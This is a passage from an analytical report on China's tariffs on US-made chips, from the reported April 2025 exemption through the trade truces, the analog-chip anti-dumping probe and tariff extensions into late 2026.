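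The omission of memory chips is the best evidence for the common reading, but it has two weaknesses. First, US shipments of memory were below about $160 million a year, so the tariff would have cost China little whether or not substitutes existed. Micron's total sales in China were larger because much of its memory comes from fabs in Asia that the tariff did not affect. Second, officials might have left memory out to punish Micron, without considering who else could supply it. In May 2023, China's internet regulator had told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's products.

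Chinese memory production has grown greatly since the exemption. CXMT's revenue reached 118.71 billion yuan ($17.80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 613.2% from a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). That implies revenue of about 16.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, which better indicates the company's size near the time of the exemption. Revenue also grew faster than supply because a memory shortage had pushed up prices.

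### Other explanations

Beijing might have had other reasons for the exemption. Industry sources cited by TrendForce named both pressure to match American exemptions as trade talks picked up and the need to maintain the supply of US chips. These motives lead to different expectations about the exemption's two oddest features, its secrecy and its exclusion of memory chips.

| Explanation | Expected treatment of memory | Expected publicity |
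|---|---|---|
| China could not quickly replace the chips | Tariff stays, because other suppliers exist | Secret, to avoid advertising a weakness |
| China was matching the US exemption | Exempt, like all other chips | Public, so that Washington notices |
| China was protecting electronics exporters | Tariff stays only if exporters can buy memory elsewhere | Private notice to importers is enough |
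| China was preparing for talks | No clear expectation | Public as a goodwill gesture, or quiet to avoid conceding first |

**Matching the United States.** On 11 April President Trump issued a memorandum, *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257*, listing goods exempt from his "reciprocal" tariffs. They included smartphones, computers, chipmaking equipment and all integrated circuits under heading 8542, including memory. The memorandum applied from 5 April and provided for refunds of duties already collected. The original order of 2 April had exempted "semiconductors", so the United States had excluded Chinese chips from these tariffs from the start, though older US duties on them remained.

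Like the American exemption, China's included refunds back to the first day of the tariff. But it came almost two weeks later and did not cover memory, and China did not publish it. Beijing also declined to treat the American exemption as a concession that it should reciprocate. It called the exemption "a small step" and urged Washington to do more to revoke the tariffs, Fortune (2025) reported.

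The two exemptions may still have had similar causes. China supplied 81.1% of American smartphone imports and 66.1% of laptop imports in 2024, according to S&P Global (2025), so the United States was also exempting goods that it could not soon buy elsewhere.

The exemptions may have been meant to protect Chinese exporters. China assembles much of the world's electronics, and Yang and Chen described the planned exemptions as a way to help Chinese industries manage the cost of the tariffs. The exclusion of memory chips fits this explanation, because exporters could buy them from South Korea.

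Exporters that import their chips under bond already owed no additional tariff, so they gained little from the exemption. The main beneficiaries would have been manufacturers selling inside China and exporters that import their chips through ordinary trade. Concern for manufacturers in general is a plausible motive for the exemption, but it is hard to separate from dependence on US chips, because a manufacturer needs protection from a chip tariff only if it can't easily buy another chip.

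Beijing may have granted the exemption to prepare for trade talks. Chen's report in the *South China Morning Post* on 25 April called it a sign of a thaw in the trade war. If Beijing meant it as a signal, it was a very faint one. On the same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun denied that the two countries were negotiating over tariffs. A government might make a concession quietly to avoid looking weak before talks, but the secrecy would fit dependence on US chips at least as well. The prospect of talks also does not explain why China exempted processors and amplifiers but not memory chips.

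Short-run dependence on US chips fits both features better than the rival explanations do. Trivium China had argued on 11 April that the tariff would punish American chipmakers, undermine Washington's effort to bring chip manufacturing home and push Chinese buyers towards Chinese fabs. Those were attractive goals for a government that had spent years subsidising its own chip industry, but Beijing abandoned most of them within two weeks. This suggests that officials expected the damage to Chinese manufacturers to outweigh these benefits, though not necessarily to be permanent.

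### What investors expected

Investors seem to have thought the tariff would help Chinese fabs. On 11 April, when the CSIA published its notice on origin, SMIC's shares rose 5.9% in Hong Kong and Hua Hong's rose 14%, as Chen reported. Several Chinese analog chip companies, including SG Micro, rose by their exchange's daily limit. SMIC's and Hua Hong's shares both fell on 25 April, when news of the exemption spread.

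Hua Hong's shares moved more than SMIC's both times. That makes sense if investors were thinking about analog chips, because Hua Hong specialises in the mature processes used to make them.

Shares of American chipmakers also moved according to where their chips were made. On 11 April Texas Instruments fell more than 8% and Intel more than 6%, while AMD, whose chips are made in Taiwan, rose 6%. Bernstein's analysts said the notice had surprised the market because investors had generally assumed that a chip's origin was where it was packaged.

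Share prices from two days are weak evidence. China announced the tariff increase to 125% on the same day as the notice, during a tariff war that was moving all technology shares, so the notice can't explain the whole rise. The exemption is a more likely cause of the falls on 25 April, because the Hang Seng Tech Index barely changed that day, but the two companies' shares could have fallen for unrelated reasons. Even if the tariff news caused all these moves, share prices reflect expected profits. A tariff can raise a foundry's profits by letting it charge more, even if the foundry can't make the chips its customers used to buy from Texas.

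## Tariffs on US-made chips from the May 2025 truce to December 2026

The exemption lost most of its value within three weeks because Chinese and American negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025 and agreed to cut the tariffs they had imposed on each other's goods in April. China Briefing's *US and China Cut Reciprocal Tariffs to 10% in 90-Day Reprieve* summarises the deal as a reduction from 125% to 10% on both sides by 14 May.

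### From 125% to 10%

China carried out its side of the deal in Announcement 7, which the Customs Tariff Commission issued on 13 May. The commission ended the measures in Announcements 5 and 6, which had raised the tariff to 84% and then 125%. That left the original 34% from Announcement 4. The commission suspended 24 percentage points of this for 90 days, starting at 12:01 on 14 May, which left a 10% tariff. The announcement applies to all goods of US origin and does not name specific products or mention exemptions.

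The table shows the landed cost of a chip with a customs value of $100, again assuming 13% VAT and no ordinary duty. It gives two figures for a processor because it is unclear whether the exemption survived.

| | Memory chip | Processor, if the exemption continued | Processor, if the exemption ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 14 May 2025 (125%) | $254.25 | $113.00 | $113.00 |
| From 14 May 2025 (10%) | $124.30 | $113.00 | $124.30 |
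| If the suspended 24 points returned (34%) | $151.42 | $113.00 | $151.42 |

The truce cut the cost of importing the memory chip by $129.95. The processor was already exempt from the tariff, so the truce did not lower its cost, and if the exemption ended, the processor became $11.30 more expensive to import. The truce may therefore have raised tariffs on most American chips while lowering them on almost everything else.

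### Did exempt chips pay the remaining 10%?

It is unclear whether the exemption continued after the 125% tariff ended. Global Trade Alert lists the exemption as ending on 13 May 2025, which would mean that American processors and analog chips owed the 10% tariff from the next day. But 13 May was also the last full day of the 125% tariff, so the date may rest only on an assumption that the two ended together. No known official text supports the date.

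The structure of the tariff gives some reason to doubt it. Chen Shaoling, the Shenzhen import agent, had seen the additional tariff fall to zero in April, so customs must have waived the original 34% from Announcement 4 as well as the later increases. Announcement 7 ended only the increases and kept the original tariff at a reduced rate. A waiver of the whole tariff would not have lapsed automatically unless the customs notice behind it set an end date or referred only to the 125% rate. Nobody has published the notice, so neither can be ruled out.

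Beijing also had less reason to keep the exemption, because most buyers could absorb a 10% tariff or pass it on, while a 125% tariff could stop a manufacturer from buying a chip at all. At the 2024 import value of $11.75 billion, a 10% tariff on all American chips would have cost importers about $1.2 billion a year before VAT, an expense unlikely to close a factory.

The published rate for US-made chips is 10%, but the rate that importers of the exempt types actually paid after 14 May 2025 is unknown. A customs declaration filed after that date for an American processor, or a broker's rate table for the eight exempt codes, would establish that rate.

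### The anti-dumping case against analog chips

On 13 September 2025 China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, which were among the products that customs had reportedly exempted from tariffs in April. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price at home or its cost. If a government finds that dumping has harmed its own industry, it can charge an extra duty on the product.

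The ministry acted on a petition filed on 23 July by the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, a provincial trade body, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). The case covers two kinds of analog chip made with mature processes of 40 nanometres or above: interface chips, which carry signals between parts of a device, and gate drivers, which switch power transistors on and off. Both are common in cars and industrial equipment.

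The petition named Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and onsemi. TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025) reports the ministry as saying that imports of the chips rose 37% from 2022 to 2024 while prices fell sharply. The 37% figure is less reliable if it comes from customs declarations, because importers declare origin loosely.

Some headlines gave a dumping margin of more than 300%, which would mean a normal value roughly four times the price charged in China. GMT8 Press' *Jiangsu Semiconductor Association* (2025) attributes the figure to the Jiangsu association's preliminary evidence, so it is an accusation by Chinese competitors, not a finding by the ministry. If the ministry had accepted it in full, the duty could have far exceeded the April tariff. With a 300% anti-dumping duty on top of the 10% tariff, $100 of these chips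 would cost $463.30 to import.

The complaint matches the low-end price war that an industry expert had described to Zhou and colleagues in April. But a price war is not necessarily dumping, since a company may have cut its prices in every market.

The investigation applies to chips of US origin, and the State Council's origin regulations cover anti-dumping measures as well as ordinary tariffs, so whether a chip is included again depends on the fab's location. Broadcom may have been less exposed than the other three companies because it outsources most of its manufacturing, largely to Taiwan.

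### Why target chips that China had just exempted?

The investigated chips fall under code 8542.39.90, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips*. That code is in the category "other integrated circuits", which Mydrivers had listed as exempt. It was probably one of the eight exempt codes, but no outlet published the full list.

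The investigation was much narrower than the April tariff, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that China exempted these chips because it needed them. The tariff had covered every analog chip from an American fab, including high-end chips for cars for which Chinese manufacturers had almost no domestic alternative, and it took effect within days. The investigation covered two product groups made with older processes, in which Chinese companies already competed. It also gave buyers up to a year to find other suppliers, although the ministry could have imposed provisional duties sooner.

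Beijing could therefore have wanted both to keep carmakers supplied with American analog chips and to help Chinese companies take the cheaper end of the market. The case gave those companies a second chance at the protection they had briefly had in April.

*China's semiconductor strategy* (Catarata, 2025), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, interprets the case as a sign of China's growing confidence in its own chips. It also reports that the four American companies together held 41% of the Chinese market, which suggests this confidence had limits. Chinese suppliers would have needed time to replace that much supply, even in products they knew how to make.

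Bargaining is the other obvious motive. The ministry (MOFCOM) announced the case the day before American and Chinese officials began trade talks in Spain. Bloomberg's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025) reported that the ministry opened a second investigation into the US chip sector at the same time. MOFCOM began its explanation of the analog case by complaining that Washington was abusing export controls to suppress China's chip and AI industries, which is unrelated to whether Texas Instruments sells gate drivers too cheaply.

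The Jiangsu association filed its petition more than seven weeks before the talks, which suggests the case was not purely a bargaining move. The industry probably had a real grievance, and the ministry probably chose a useful moment to take it up. Either way, the investigation is poor evidence that China had stopped needing American analog chips in general. At most, it shows that officials thought the country could manage with fewer of the simpler ones.

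### What happened to the investigation

The anti-dumping case may have ended with the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to terminate its investigations of American chip companies, including this one. An unnamed US official gave the same account in a report carried by SupplyChainBrain, a logistics news site.

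Both accounts come from the American side. OSW (2025), a Polish foreign policy think tank, noted that the White House's list of Chinese concessions was notably longer and more detailed than the Chinese ministry's. The White House also wrote that China would suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March, but China kept the 10% tariff on US goods. The fact sheet may have described China's promise about chip investigations accurately, but it is not enough to establish that China kept the promise.

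No known ministry notice ends or suspends the analog case. This is a little surprising, because the ministry published several notices between 7 and 10 November to carry out other parts of the deal, such as those on rare earth exports and port fees, according to China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025).

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the ministry's consultation on the case as closing on 28 November, four weeks after the truce. The ministry set that deadline on 22 October, when it sent out its questionnaires, so the listing may only reflect the original schedule and not mean that the investigation was still running.

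The ministry had expected to finish the investigation by 13 September 2026 but could extend it by six months in special circumstances, according to *China launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips*, a report on the Guangdong news site Newsgd. If the case was still open in December 2026, the ministry must have extended it, and the extension would run out in March 2027. The ministry may also have dropped the case without announcing it, much as customs had dropped the tariff.

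A duty would have come at a bad time for Chinese buyers. By July 2026 analog chips were in short supply and Texas Instruments was raising its prices, so the low 2024 prices cited in the petition were no longer the market's main problem.

### Three extensions of the truce

China has kept the 10% tariff throughout the truce and has repeatedly extended the suspension of the other 24 points.

| Start of suspension | Length | Announced in |
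|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | 90 days | Announcement 7 of 2025 |
| 12 August 2025 | 90 days | Stockholm joint statement |
| 10 November 2025 | One year | Announcement 10 of 2025 |
| 10 November 2026 | Two months | Commission notice of 9 November 2026 |

The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) contains the first extension of the tariff suspension. After the Busan summit, the Customs Tariff Commission extended the suspension a second time, for a year. Neither the statement nor the commission's announcement mentions chips specifically.

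The latest extension is much shorter, running from 1:01 p.m. on 10 November 2026 until 10 January 2027, the date to which both governments had agreed in September to extend their wider truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry was confident of progress towards a further extension before the end of the year. If the suspension lapsed, the published tariff would return to 34%, not 125%, because China ended the two later increases outright.

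The main threat to the arrangement is a change in US tariffs. US courts had ruled the earlier tariffs on Chinese goods invalid, and Washington planned to replace them with tariffs under Section 301, a law on unfair foreign trade practices. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026) reports that China's tariff commission said it would monitor US actions and adjust its own tariffs in response.

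In late November the United States proposed new Section 301 duties of 15% to 20% on China and 13 other economies, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Analysts cited in The Star's *Could potential US tariffs put the US-China trade truce at risk?* (2026) thought the truce would probably survive if the duties stayed at or below 20%. Beijing had shown restraint when Washington imposed Section 301 tariffs in July, condemning them but holding off on retaliation, according to Xu's *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (2026). The 10% rate was still the latest known published rate in early December 2026.

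### No chips on the September 2026 lists

In September 2026, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two governments published lists of goods for lower tariffs, each covering about $30 billion of trade. The agreement did not cover chips or other strategically important sectors, according to Chan and Leung (2026) in *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts*, a report for the Associated Press. China's list had 1,619 American items, including farm products, timber, coal and medical equipment. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, described the listed goods as "nonsensitive".

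The lists did not change any tariff immediately. The White House's terms committed the two sides only to review the goods with a view to lower tariffs, and gave no rates or timetable, according to AFP's *White House releases list of products US, China could tax less* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that tariffs on about 90% of the goods would fall to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary rates China charges most trading partners, once both countries had completed their domestic procedures (China Daily's *Sino-US trade gets reciprocal tariff cut boost* (2026)).

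The ordinary tariff on chips is zero, so including them among those goods would have publicly given importers the same exemption that customs reportedly granted privately in April 2025. Their absence doesn't show whether the private exemption was still in force. China might have left chips out because importers were already paying no tariff, or because it wanted to keep the 10% tariff as leverage in negotiations. The lists were also meant for uncontroversial goods, and semiconductors were hardly uncontroversial by 2026.
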